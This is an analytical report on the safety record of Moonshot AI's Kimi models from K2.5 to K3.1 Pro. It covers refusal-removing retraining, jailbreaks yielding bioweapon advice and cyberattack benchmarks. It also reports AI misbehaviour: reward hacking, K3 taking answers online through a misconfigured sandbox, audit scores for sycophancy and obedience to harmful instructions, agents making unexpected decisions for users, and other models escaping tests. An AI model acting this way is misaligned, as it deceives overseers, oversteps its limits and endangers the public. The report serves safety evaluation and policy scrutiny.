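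CAISI also measured political censorship by counting how often a model's answers agreed with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. K2 Thinking's answers did so about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English, and hardly at all in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI published no results on weapons assistance or on whether the model would resist its operators.

### K2.5 and its swarm of agents

Moonshot released K2.5 in January 2026. It published the finished model's weights but no training code, according to the European Open Source AI Index. In its announcement, *Kimi K2.5*, Moonshot called the model "a meaningful step toward AGI for the open-source community". The announcement has no section on safety.

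K2.5's main new feature was the "agent swarm". The model could split a job among as many as 100 copies acting as sub-agents, without a person having to plan how to divide the work. Together, the copies made up to 1,500 tool calls. A supervisor would find this harder to follow than one agent working step by step, and the announcement includes no advice on supervising it.

Moonshot AI ran into a small alignment problem while training the swarm. It rewarded the coordinating model for starting sub-agents, because otherwise the model tended to do everything itself. But the model could then raise its score by starting many sub-agents that did nothing useful. Moonshot called this "reward-hacking", added a reward for completed subtasks, and phased out both rewards during training. Yang had used the same idea to describe his staff, and his engineers treated it as a performance problem. The fix worked,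 but cheating that trainers couldn't recognize would be much harder to correct.

Moonshot also included CyberGym, which tests how well a model can reproduce vulnerabilities in real software, among its coding benchmarks. Security engineers and attackers both need this skill. Under a frontier safety framework, a developer might use the result to decide whether to release a model, but Moonshot presented it only as a measure of programming skill.

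### An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5

Moonshot had released K2.5 without a safety evaluation, so outside researchers did their own and published it in April 2026 as *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5*. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 454*, their affiliations included the Californian research centre Constellation, the Anthropic Fellows Program, and universities in the United States, Britain, Canada and Israel. They compared K2.5 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V3.2, and with two American models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

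#### Weapons

The researchers asked the models about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. They found that K2.5 had "similar dual-use capabilities to GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5" but refused significantly less often. Dual-use knowledge is useful for both legitimate work and weapons. Clark describes K2.5 as "a bit more dangerous" on biological tasks and says it was more likely to discuss subjects such as dangerous virology.

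Kimi may give a useful answer to a vaccine researcher whom Claude turns away, and some of the American models' refusals were probably unnecessary. But a developer that wants to be more permissive has a particular reason to measure what its model can do, and Moonshot published no such measurement for K2.5. Similar ability on test questions doesn't prove that a novice could build a weapon with K2.5's help, since laboratory work also takes materials and practice.

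#### Hacking

K2.5 was competent but not expert at cybersecurity tasks. It did worse than the American models and much better than DeepSeek V3.2. Its lead over DeepSeek was larger than the one CAISI had found for K2 Thinking, although the two teams tested different versions of both companies' models.

#### Misalignment

The researchers also ran an automated behavioural audit, in which software typically puts a model through many invented situations and another model grades its behaviour. K2.5 scored substantially worse than GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 on four measures: misaligned behaviour, flattery of users, obedience to harmful instructions from the business running the model, and cooperation with people trying to misuse it.

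The last three are failures in which the model complies too readily. They increase the risk of misuse, but they don't suggest that the model would resist being switched off. Only the first measure could bear directly on loss of control, but it is a general score for misaligned behaviour, which can combine serious acts with trivial ones.

Clark found this the most striking result and saw in it "a very real east-west divide". A comparison of two Chinese and two American models is weak evidence for such a divide. The American companies may have put more effort into training against this kind of audit, which Moonshot could also do.

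Audit results can also be too favourable if a model recognizes that it is being tested and behaves better as a result. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research if an AI company used them as coding assistants. It found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, could tell a test from real use when asked. Part of Claude's advantage over K2.5 could therefore come from behaving better when it recognizes a test, though there is no evidence of this in the K2.5 results.

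#### Political censorship

K2.5 refused sensitive questions about Chinese politics more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Pro, but less often than DeepSeek V3.2. Clark says he saw no equivalent test on sensitive Western topics, which makes it hard to tell political repression from cultural familiarity.

K2.5 was more guarded than the American models about Chinese politics but less guarded about weapons. Chinese content rules give Moonshot a strong reason to control political answers, though the model could also have learned this caution from its training data.

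#### Removing the refusals

An expert red-teamer then retrained K2.5 to refuse fewer requests. The retraining took about ten hours and less than $500 of computing. Refusals on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, fell from 100% to 5%. The altered model would give detailed instructions for building bombs, choosing targets for terrorist attacks and making chemical weapons, and it kept nearly all of its other abilities. Clark does not say whether anyone checked that the weapons instructions would work.

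Before retraining, K2.5 refused 100% of HarmBench requests, but it refused fewer weapons requests than its American rivals in the more specialized tests. Moonshot had included HarmBench prompts as one of the 47 topics in its evaluation of K2. Even a perfect score on those prompts would have given little assurance about biology.

The refusal gap matters when people use Kimi through Moonshot's own service, or download it and don't retrain it. But a determined group with the hardware to run K2.5 and someone who knows how to retrain it can remove the refusals for $500, whether the refusal rate started at 60% or 100%. The important finding about the risk from such a group is that K2.5's dual-use abilities matched those of the best American models, whose weights are not public. Any capable model released openly has this problem, and better refusal training at Moonshot would not have solved it.

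### How much the contrast with American companies shows

A system card for a leading American model normally covers weapons assistance, hacking ability, misaligned behaviour and the strength of refusals. For K2.5, outside researchers tested these and published their results about three months after the weights came out. If they had found that K2.5 could guide a novice to a working pathogen, Moonshot could not have recalled the weights. By contrast, UK AISI tested an early version of Opus 4.5 before the final model was released, when Anthropic could still have delayed or changed it.

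System cards are not independent audits, however. CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, points out that AI companies measure safety privately, against their own standards, and don't have to publish the results. An American company can choose tests that make its model look good or leave out one that makes it look bad. Moonshot's open weights allowed stricter scrutiny because outsiders could retrain K2.5 themselves, which they can't do with a model whose weights are private.

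The evaluation's ties to Anthropic, a competitor of Moonshot, also call for some caution. The Anthropic Fellows Program was one of several institutions that took part, Anthropic's model was among the comparisons, and Clark is one of Anthropic's founders. The concern is smaller because OpenAI's model also scored better than K2.5 on refusals and in the audit, and because anyone can download K2.5 and repeat the tests. Clark thought the work mainly proved that Moonshot "made a very good model", with safety problems less severe than DeepSeek's.

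Moonshot does not appear to have publicly replied to the evaluation. It could have disputed the choice of questions or published any internal tests it had.

### K2.6: five days alone

Moonshot launched K2.6 on 21 April 2026, according to Lv (2026), in *China's Moonshot AI Releases Kimi K2.6, Pushing Boundaries in Coding, Multi-Agent Capabilities*. That was the day after Clark's newsletter appeared, too soon for a considered response. The announcement, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6*, does not mention the evaluation and has no safety section. It mentions safety only once, claiming "enhanced safety awareness during extended research tasks", and gives no definition, test or score.

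The swarm had grown to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps. In one demonstration, K2.6 spent 13 hours rewriting parts of an open-source program that matches trades on a financial exchange, changing more than 4,000 lines of code. Moonshot AI also introduced an internal benchmark for agents that run continuously, covering coding, messaging, research, scheduling and memory. The company singled out K2.6's gains on work "without human oversight". The benchmark's five areas do not include staying within permissions or stopping when told to.

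The most significant example came from Moonshot's own reinforcement-learning infrastructure team, which let an agent running on K2.6 operate by itself for five days, monitoring systems, responding to incidents and carrying out operations. This put an AI system in charge of part of the systems used to train its successors, though it was not recursive self-improvement, because keeping servers running is not research. An agent in that position could do a lot of damage by mistake, and one with its own aims would have an unusual opportunity to pursue them.

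Moonshot published an anonymized log of the agent's work, which is more than many companies would share. Moonshot did not say what was off limits to the agent, who was monitoring it or how they would have stopped it. Staff may well have had sound answers to all three questions.

Moonshot was aware of how other companies report on safety. It cited the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 as its source for rival models' scores on a web-search benchmark.

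## Kimi K3: outside tests and Moonshot's response

Outside researchers reported on K2 Thinking and K2.5 only after Moonshot had published the weights. British and American government testers reported on Kimi K3 four days before its weights were published. They found that K3 could occasionally complete a cyberattack on a weakly defended network, and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Moonshot published the weights on schedule. Over the next two months, one security company reported that K3 had cheated on a test by going online, and another reported that Kimi models gave advice on biological weapons once someone had broken their safeguards.

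### The launch on 16 July

In its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI introduced a model with 2.8 trillion parameters and promised to release its full weights by 27 July. Moonshot conceded that K3 trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall, but published scores close to theirs on many coding and office tasks. 李 (2026) reports in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* that the company stopped taking new consumer subscriptions 48 hours after the launch, when demand was close to the limit of its computing capacity.

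The post has no safety section, but one of the three limitations it lists concerns control. Moonshot warned that K3 might show "excessive proactiveness", making "unexpected decisions on the user's behalf" in response to a minor problem or an unclear request, because its training had emphasized long, difficult tasks. If customers need an agent to stay within firm boundaries, Moonshot advised them to write stricter constraints into its instructions.

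This warning is more useful to an operator than the undefined "enhanced safety awareness" that Moonshot claimed for K2.6, because it describes an agent that goes beyond what its user asked for and gives a likely cause. But the remedy works only if K3 obeys the extra instructions, and Moonshot gave no figure for how often K3 oversteps or how much the instructions help. The warning also doesn't distinguish minor oversteps, such as renaming a file without asking, from serious ones, such as deleting a database.

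Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, also acknowledged to reporters on 21 July that hallucinations, a model's confident false statements, could not be eliminated completely. If he is right, no one can build the error-free model that Yang thought would need no interpretability.

The post also describes K3 doing some of Moonshot's own research work. Late in development, an early version did most of the team's kernel optimization, tuning the low-level programs that determine how fast AI chips run. In a 48-hour run without human help, K3 designed a small chip, only in simulation, for a tiny model based on K3's architecture. On PostTrainBench, which measures how well agents train another language model, K3 scored 36.6, behind Fable 5 (41.4) and slightly ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol (34.6).

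Kernel work is closer to recursive self-improvement than the server maintenance K2.6 had done, because faster kernels let the same chips train a larger model or finish training sooner, though it is still one task among many. Moonshot's post used the phrase "recursive self-improvement" for K3's 120 or more rounds of revision to an interactive report on the chip industry, rather than for the kernel work.

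### The British and American tests

On 23 July UK AISI and CAISI published a joint preliminary assessment of K3's hacking ability. They used two main tests.

ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. It scores how far the model gets towards an exploit, a program that turns a flaw into an attack. The scale runs from minor steps, with crashing the software near the bottom, up to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target's machine.

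The other test, called "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and must complete 32 steps, ending with data theft. The institutes estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. They compared K3 with leading American models and with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, which was the best open-weight model at hacking as of June. The exact ExploitBench scores below come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

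| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Flaws taken as far as arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. Four closed models had done so before, and the two best succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself if someone told it to and gave it initial access.

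One success in ten is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. But an attacker may need only one success, and if the true rate is 10%, at least one of ten attempts will succeed about 65% of the time. The institutes allowed K3 up to 100 million tokens per attempt. That would cost at most $1,500 at Moonshot's highest launch price per token, so the expense would not deter many criminal groups.

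A real company would be harder to attack than this network, which had no defenders and contained a path built for an attacker to find. Setting off alarms also didn't count against K3. In a real attack, a failed first attempt might alert the victim and cause the next nine to fail. TechInformed points out that the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so K3's average of 17 steps doesn't mean it can do half the work.

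The institutes ran only some of their cyber tests on K3 because of how it was hosted. They based its overall cyber score on ExploitBench alone, so the score has a wider confidence interval than the other models' scores. K3 trails the leading American models by too much for this uncertainty to change the ranking. Its lead over GLM-5.2 is smaller, but that lead appeared in both tests. The assessment did not cover biological weapons, deception or resistance to being shut down.

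#### Ability is different from availability

The institutes tested the American models with their system-level safeguards turned off. These safeguards are filters that a company runs around a model to catch dangerous requests and answers. Testing without them shows the most a model can do, but the public versions have them on. K3's own safeguards, by contrast, did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks.

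The table therefore compares the models' capabilities but doesn't show how much help a criminal could get from them as a customer. Someone who can't get past the filters on an American model might get more help from K3, despite its much lower scores.

A model that doesn't refuse security work is also useful to defenders. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face, a site that hosts many open models, fought off an attempted break-in by OpenAI models with help from open-weight models. The assessment did not measure whether K3 helps attackers more than defenders, and the answer may depend on how quickly companies repair their systems.

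K3 fits a trend UK AISI had already described. The institute had estimated that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. It warned that open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". In its Frontier AI Trends Report, UK AISI said it intended to test K3 on the same basis as other open models once the weights were public.

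#### Moonshot's four days

Moonshot does not appear to have replied publicly to the assessment. Park (2026) says in *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real* that the company did not answer questions about it, but the article appears to be machine-written and is a weak source.

Moonshot still had four days to delay releasing the weights. It also had a reasonable argument for going ahead, since anyone could already download GLM-5.2 and K3 was only moderately better at hacking. That argument depends on the size of the improvement, so it weakens if each developer compares its new model with the last open one and the small improvements add up. In October, Moonshot announced that it had reduced the hacking ability of K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026).

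### The distillation dispute

On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's top technology official, wrote on X that Moonshot had "distilled Anthropic's Fable for the development of its K3 model". Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the same day that the government might put Moonshot on a trade blacklist and impose sanctions, according to The Standard's *US accuses Chinas Moonshot of stealing from Anthropics Fable*.

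The administration did not object to distillation or open weights as such. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes Kratsios defending "legitimate AI distillation" as a way to make smaller, more efficient models. He accused Moonshot of copying secretly and on a large scale. According to the German broadcaster DW, he also claimed that the company had built an internal system to do this and kept changing access methods to avoid detection.

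Anthropic had made a similar complaint in February. It said it had linked more than 3.4 million exchanges with its Claude models to Moonshot, and that hundreds of fake accounts had been used to learn from Claude's reasoning, coding and tool use. The complaint came before Fable, so it can't show that Moonshot copied that model, but it makes the later accusation easier to believe.

#### Moonshot's answers

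Huang had denied the rumours on 21 July, the day before Kratsios's post. He said the core of K3's improvement came from original work on its architecture and that the model was not a distilled copy of an existing one. His denial does not rule out that K3 is mostly original but learned some of its skills from Claude's answers.

华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi"偷师"Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* reports that a Moonshot employee, Randy Xia, responded to the accusation by joking that the company deserved a Guinness World Record. According to Xia, Anthropic released Fable on 1 July and K3 went online on 15 July, which would have left Moonshot about two weeks to study Fable, distil it, and train and launch a new model.

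Two weeks is far too short to build a model of K3's size from nothing, but it might be enough to add Fable's answers to the last stage of training, when a developer teaches an almost finished model to follow instructions and use tools. The joke is a better argument against the claim that K3 is a copy of Fable than against the claim that K3 was trained partly on Fable's answers. It was also one employee's post, and the company did not respond when CyberScoop asked for comment.

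China's Commerce Ministry responded on behalf of the industry, saying that the accusations had no factual basis and that many American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the statement as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* and describes it as the Chinese government's first direct response.

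Researchers interviewed by Shen (2026) for *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* pointed to the lack of evidence for the US claim. According to 李, even Dean Ball of OpenAI, who attacked K3 for reducing frontier developers' profits, accepted that distillation could not explain K3's performance. The US government may have evidence that it can't publish, but outsiders can't assess it.

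#### A possible reason for K3's uneven abilities

K3 comes close to the best American models at ordinary programming but is far behind them at writing exploits. The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain the difference. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a large collection of Claude's answers would contain plenty of good code but few good exploits, and a model trained on it would have the same gap.

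That would matter for judging K3's danger, because its weakness at hacking would then come partly from Anthropic's precautions. Moonshot could accidentally remove that weakness by producing more of its own training data. If Moonshot had instead chosen to leave exploits out of K3's training, the weakness would be a safety measure that the company could keep in later models. Neither the launch post nor Huang's reported remarks mention such a choice.

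The explanation is plausible but unproven. Another Decoder article, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, reports that K3 is also well behind in mathematics, a subject Anthropic has no obvious reason to filter. K3 may be weaker on the hardest problems of every kind. Moonshot may also have spent little effort on exploits because few customers pay for them.

### The weights and their paperwork

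Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, along with a technical report and some of its infrastructure, including tools for running many agents at once. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, describes the architecture, gives scores on 45 benchmarks and explains how to run the model. Like the launch post, it has no safety section and reports no test of dangerous abilities. Most customers are likely to read the launch post and the card, rather than the longer technical report, before they use K3.

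One footnote in the card covers refusals on Moonshot's in-house coding benchmark, which has 80 tasks, some of them about cybersecurity and safety. Fable 5 refused one task and passed 13 others to a fallback, an older model that takes over in Anthropic's system when Fable declines. GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber filter blocked ten tasks, and GPT-5.5 refused three. The card gives no such figure for K3.

Moonshot had good reason to publish these numbers, because readers should know that a refusal lowers a rival's score. But in the footnote it treats caution only as a disadvantage in a coding comparison. It could also have used the same 80 tasks to show how often K3 complied with requests that American companies considered too risky to answer.

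K3 also has its own licence, which, according to TechInformed, lets people use, modify and distribute the model. Companies that sell access on a large enough scale need a separate agreement with Moonshot, and products above certain sizes must display its branding. These conditions don't apply to internal use.

Those terms protect Moonshot's income. The separate agreements might give it some influence over large hosting companies, which could watch for misuse as Moonshot does on its own service. But they give Moonshot no influence over someone who runs K3 privately, and a licence is unlikely to deter a person planning a cyberattack.

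### K3 goes online during a test

On 6 August Frontier Security, an American cybersecurity firm, announced that K3 had got out of a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for testing software. DealStreetAsia's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment*, a Reuters story, reported that K3 had "bypassed" a sandbox developed by the British institute.

The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) reports that Frontier was running the test itself, on software from UK AISI, to see how well K3 could defend a system. A configuration mistake had left the sandbox connected to the internet. K3 detected the connection, found the answers online and used them instead of solving the problem, but it did not attack anyone.

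This was reward hacking, which Moonshot had already seen while training K2.5. It also resembles the "unexpected decisions" in the launch post, although nobody has shown that the same training caused both. A developer that looked only at the final result would have recorded K3's run as a success. Frontier recommends that testers block internet access by default and check a model's actions as well as its answers.

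The incident is limited evidence about loss of control. K3 did something its testers had not intended, but there is no report that it hid its actions, tried to keep running or resisted correction. The Next Web does not report whether K3's instructions forbade looking for answers online. If they did, K3 broke a rule, which is more worrying than using a resource nobody had forbidden. The test also can't show whether K3 would have solved the task honestly, given up or tried to break out if the connection had been closed.

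Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, went further, saying that K3 lacks guardrails and that this makes it "a very good hacking model", according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026). The government tests support the claim that K3 lacks guardrails. But this incident doesn't show that K3 is good at hacking, because using an open connection takes little skill. ExploitBench is a much better measure of hacking ability, and K3 was far behind the leaders on it.

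American models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had done worse that summer, leaving their test environments and then breaking into other organizations' systems. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, placed three incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models at Level 2 of its loss-of-control scale.

Frontier argues that K3 may still be the greater concern because anyone can download it, while the American models were either unreleased or running with safeguards that testers had deliberately lowered. This is a fair point about how many people could be affected, but the American incidents are much stronger evidence than K3's about whether a model will cross a boundary by force.

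A Moonshot representative did not immediately comment when Bloomberg asked about Frontier's findings. The company's engineers could have said whether K3 had taken similar shortcuts during training and whether they had tried to stop it from doing so.

### Advice on biological weapons

In July, Mindgard, a company that tests the security of AI systems, found that a jailbreak could get two of Moonshot's models, K2.6 and K3 Swarm, to explain how to make biological weapons and carry out assassinations. A jailbreak is a set of instructions designed to get a model past its limits. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, told the BBC that a jailbroken Kimi would discuss any topic and offer ideas about other harmful topics without being asked. Albanian Daily News' *Chinese AI tool Told Researchers How to Make Bioweapons* (2026) carries the BBC's report.

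Mindgard's finding is good evidence that Kimi's safeguards can fail. It is weak evidence that Kimi could help someone build a weapon, because Mindgard has not shown that the answers would work. The independent evaluation of K2.5 is more informative about that risk, because it compared the model's weapons-related abilities with those of American models.

The risk here is misuse, because even a jailbroken model's unprompted ideas serve its user's apparent purpose. Mindgard also believed that hackers could use a jailbroken K2.6 to run code on the computers behind it and connect to the internet, which could make it a base for cyberattacks. Such attacks would be serious, but people would still be directing them.

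A jailbreak may also have to get past a filter outside the model. Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, tested K3 both on Moonshot's own service, with a filter switched on, and from the published weights on another company's computers, with no such filter. A safeguard that works on Moonshot's service may therefore be missing from a downloaded copy of the model.

Mindgard emailed Moonshot on 27 July, the day the K3 weights came out, and again about a week later. It published a blog post on 12 September. Mindgard says Moonshot got in touch only after the BBC had asked it for comment, in September, according to *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026). Moonshot then began an internal review. It told the BBC that it was discussing the findings with Mindgard and welcomed outside input "as a key pillar for building better and safer AI".

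Moonshot also emailed Mindgard to ask for more details, and said that internal evaluations had generally shown "a high refusal rate for these types of requests". This is a rare sign that the company tests its recent models on such requests, but Moonshot gave no score for the evaluations and did not describe them.

A high refusal rate is also compatible with Mindgard's findings, because in Moonshot's own 2025 test K2 refused plain requests far more reliably than persistently reworded ones. Moonshot would have answered Mindgard better by reporting how often K2.6 and K3 refuse persistently reworded requests.

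The review may lead Moonshot to block this jailbreak on its own service. But people who run the weights themselves don't need a jailbreak, because they can train the model to stop refusing, as the red-teamer did with K2.5.

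## Kimi K3.1 Pro: Moonshot limits a dangerous ability

On 24 October 2026 Moonshot announced that it had weakened the hacking ability of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, because it was going to publish the weights. This is the strongest evidence against the charge that the company is silent about dangerous AI, since Moonshot measured a risk, changed the model to reduce it and published the result. The effect was modest, though. On Moonshot's own test, K3.1 Pro still wrote working exploits more than twice as often as K3, and by December it had matched a closed American model from June in simulated attacks.

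### What Moonshot removed

K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the later stage of training in which a developer teaches a model to carry out tasks. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes reinforcement learning across "hundreds of downstream domains" at once. It is a launch post, not a technical report, and Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that it gives no details of the training data or computing power. The post does have a section on cybersecurity, whereas the posts for K2.5, K2.6 and K3 had no safety section.

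As Moonshot scaled up post-training, the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company traced this to security material in the general data from the middle of training and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Maier concludes that nobody trained the model to hack on purpose. That may be true of the company's intentions, but rewarding a model for solving security tasks directly teaches it the skill.

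Moonshot then removed the security material from both sources and kept the ordinary programming tasks. The removed material in the first source would have let the model read about things like how a certain kind of flaw works, and that in the second would have let it practice by trying approaches and repeating those that worked. Since K3.1 Pro started from K3, it probably kept whatever K3 already knew about hacking.

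### Why removal can protect more than refusal

Refusal training leaves a model's dangerous knowledge in place, so the red-teamer who retrained K2.5 only had to teach it to answer.

Never having learned a skill is a real advantage for a model with open weights, because that kind of retraining can't unlock a skill the model doesn't have. To teach it the skill, an attacker would have to collect security material, build practice tasks and pay to train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Few groups can do this, and those that can are less likely to need the model's help.

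Removing the ability has weaknesses too. A lot of security material is public, and K3.1 Pro can read about a million tokens at once, so a user could give it a textbook on exploits. *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security site, points out that nobody yet knows how hard it would be to restore the lost ability with further training. Moonshot could find out by giving a red team a fixed budget to retrain the model and then repeating the test.

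Removing the skill also makes the model less useful to everyone who would use it, including companies testing their own networks. A model that keeps the skill but refuses harmful requests can, at least in principle, help those companies and turn away attackers.

### 81.0% against 90.5%

Moonshot measured the effect on an internal benchmark, xdev-bench-hard. Its tasks use recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the Exim mail server and Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and the software's usual defences are switched on. To pass, the model must run code of its own choosing on the target and retrieve a hidden string. It has three attempts and no tight time limit.

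Moonshot compared the released model with a version trained the same way but without the removals. In *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Constantin (2026) also gives Moonshot's scores for K3 and for DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model.

| Model | Tasks solved | Tasks failed |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 19.0% |
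| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 14.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removals | 90.5% | 9.5% |

The removals raised the model's failure rate from about one task in ten to one in five. This matters most when an attacker needs to exploit one particular flaw. An attacker who will take any victim loses little, since the model still solves about four tasks in five.

These percentages overstate what the model could do in real attacks. As Antipov explains, a real attacker often has no hint and no source code, so a score of 81% doesn't mean that Kimi can break into eight programs out of ten. But a real attacker can try more than three times. If every attempt had the same chance of success, six attempts would raise the released model's score from 81% to about 96%. The true figure would be lower, because the model probably can't do some tasks however many times it tries.

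The benchmark may also be very small. All four scores exactly match a test of 21 tasks with 7, 17, 18 and 19 solved, though a multiple of 21 would also fit. If there were only 21 tasks, the model solved two fewer with the removals, and two equally able models could differ by that much through luck. The improvement over K3 would be ten tasks, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

That improvement is the more important result. Without the removals, the extra training would have raised K3's score by 57 points, and the removals reduced that gain by only a sixth. The released model still scored nearly 48 points higher than K3, even though Moonshot had tried to take the security material out. Moonshot says that general skill at programming, finding bugs and carrying out long tasks also makes a model better at hacking. If so, each improvement in coding will also improve hacking, and Moonshot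 can't offset this by removing the same security data again.

Maier calls the figures a rare comparison of a model with and without such a measure, and suggests that other developers could be asked for the same. To make the comparison, Moonshot had to train a version that was better at hacking than the one it released, so it has to keep that version from being stolen.

### The aim not to extend the frontier

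Moonshot aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to the Reuters story *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model*. This resembles a rule in a frontier safety framework because it describes a level of ability that would count against a release. But this is only an aim, and Moonshot decides for itself whether it has met it.

The word "absolute" makes the aim easier to meet, because it includes closed models in the comparison. Moonshot could release the open model that is best at hacking, as long as a closed model was better. The company said K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Maier objects that outsiders can't check this, because the comparison rests on an internal benchmark.

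Nobody outside the American companies can measure the whole frontier. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November, describes a run in which its cyber model confirmed 948 flaws in the Linux kernel and wrote patches for them, at a cost of $1.2 million. Each flaw would let someone with limited access to a machine take more control of it. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, reports that the model is unreleased. Moonshot's comparison with public models is the more useful one, since other people can test those models.

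The aim also becomes less restrictive whenever a competitor improves, unlike a limit based on the harm a model could do. If a closed model could shut down a country's power grid, Moonshot could release an open model that was almost as capable and still meet its aim, although only the closed model's owner could later withdraw its model.

Whether Moonshot's aim required it to act in October depends on how closed models score on the same benchmark. If the best of them solve more than 90.5% of tasks, Moonshot could have released the unrestricted version and still met its aim, so it did more than it had promised. If they solve fewer, Moonshot may have met its aim only because of the removals.

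A better argument for a relative limit is that a delay gives defenders time. Moonshot says cyber capability should spread gradually. During a gap of three months or more, software makers can use closed models to find and fix flaws before an equally able open model reaches criminals. OpenAI's work on Linux is an example. But a patch protects only those who install it, and a hospital running old software may still not have done so a year later.

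#### Biology and loss of control

The aim covers only hacking, and Moonshot does not appear to have announced a similar measure for biological weapons, although Mindgard's complaint about them had become public six weeks earlier. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026), a report from the research group FAR.AI, found that K3.1 Pro answered only 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but that its refusals could be defeated in all three areas.

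Removing data might work better for biology than it did for hacking. Hacking ability grows out of the programming skill that Moonshot's customers pay for, so the company can't remove one without damaging the other. Few of those customers need information from Kimi on how to make a pathogen more dangerous. Filtering out that information would still hinder some legitimate researchers, and the model's general scientific skill might partly make up for what was removed, but the trade-off looks better than it does for hacking.

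The aim has nothing to do with loss of control either. The launch post promotes K3.1 Pro's ability to work alone for long periods, such as when it spent 167 "missions" teaching a simulated human body to walk. The post does contain one hint that Moonshot watches for a related problem. On a test of financial analysis, Moonshot gave a score of zero to rival models' runs that had looked up the reference answers online. K3 had done something similar in Frontier's test in August. Moonshot can evidently detect this behaviour, and a figure for how often its own models do it would help show whether they stay within their instructions.

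### The case for giving defenders open weights

Moonshot argues that open weights can improve security because they let more organizations inspect and repair their own software. It singles out older systems, which rarely get a proper security review.

This argument has considerable merit. A bank or a defence contractor may be unwilling to send its source code to an outside company, American or Chinese, and with open weights it can run the model on its own machines. It also doesn't have to worry that a filter will mistake an audit for an attack, or that the developer will cut off its access. Kimi's prices help smaller organizations that can't host such a large model themselves. According to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, they are a third lower than K3's and half those of Claude Opus 5.5.

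Finding a flaw helps both attackers and defenders, but the steps that follow favour the attacker. A criminal needs only one working exploit, while a defender has to find the flaw first, write a patch that doesn't break anything else, and get everyone to install it. Organizations with neglected old systems often lack the staff for this, which is partly why the systems are neglected. A free model makes it cheaper to find flaws but doesn't provide the staff to fix them.

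The argument is also hard to reconcile with the removals. If defenders gain more from the skill than attackers do, Moonshot made the world slightly less safe by reducing it, and if attackers gain more, the 81% that remains is a problem. Moonshot could answer that defenders benefit mainly from finding flaws and attackers from exploiting them, so a model should be good at finding flaws and poor at exploiting them. But the two skills are hard to separate, because writing an exploit is one way to prove that a flaw is real, and OpenAI's Linux project relied on it. The material Moonshot removed concerned both skills, while the benchmark measures only exploitation. A second score for finding and repairing flaws would show how much the removals reduced the model's usefulness to defenders.

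### After the release

Moonshot released the model's weights on schedule. It had promised them by 4 November, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that they were on Hugging Face. The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists a licence specific to the model.

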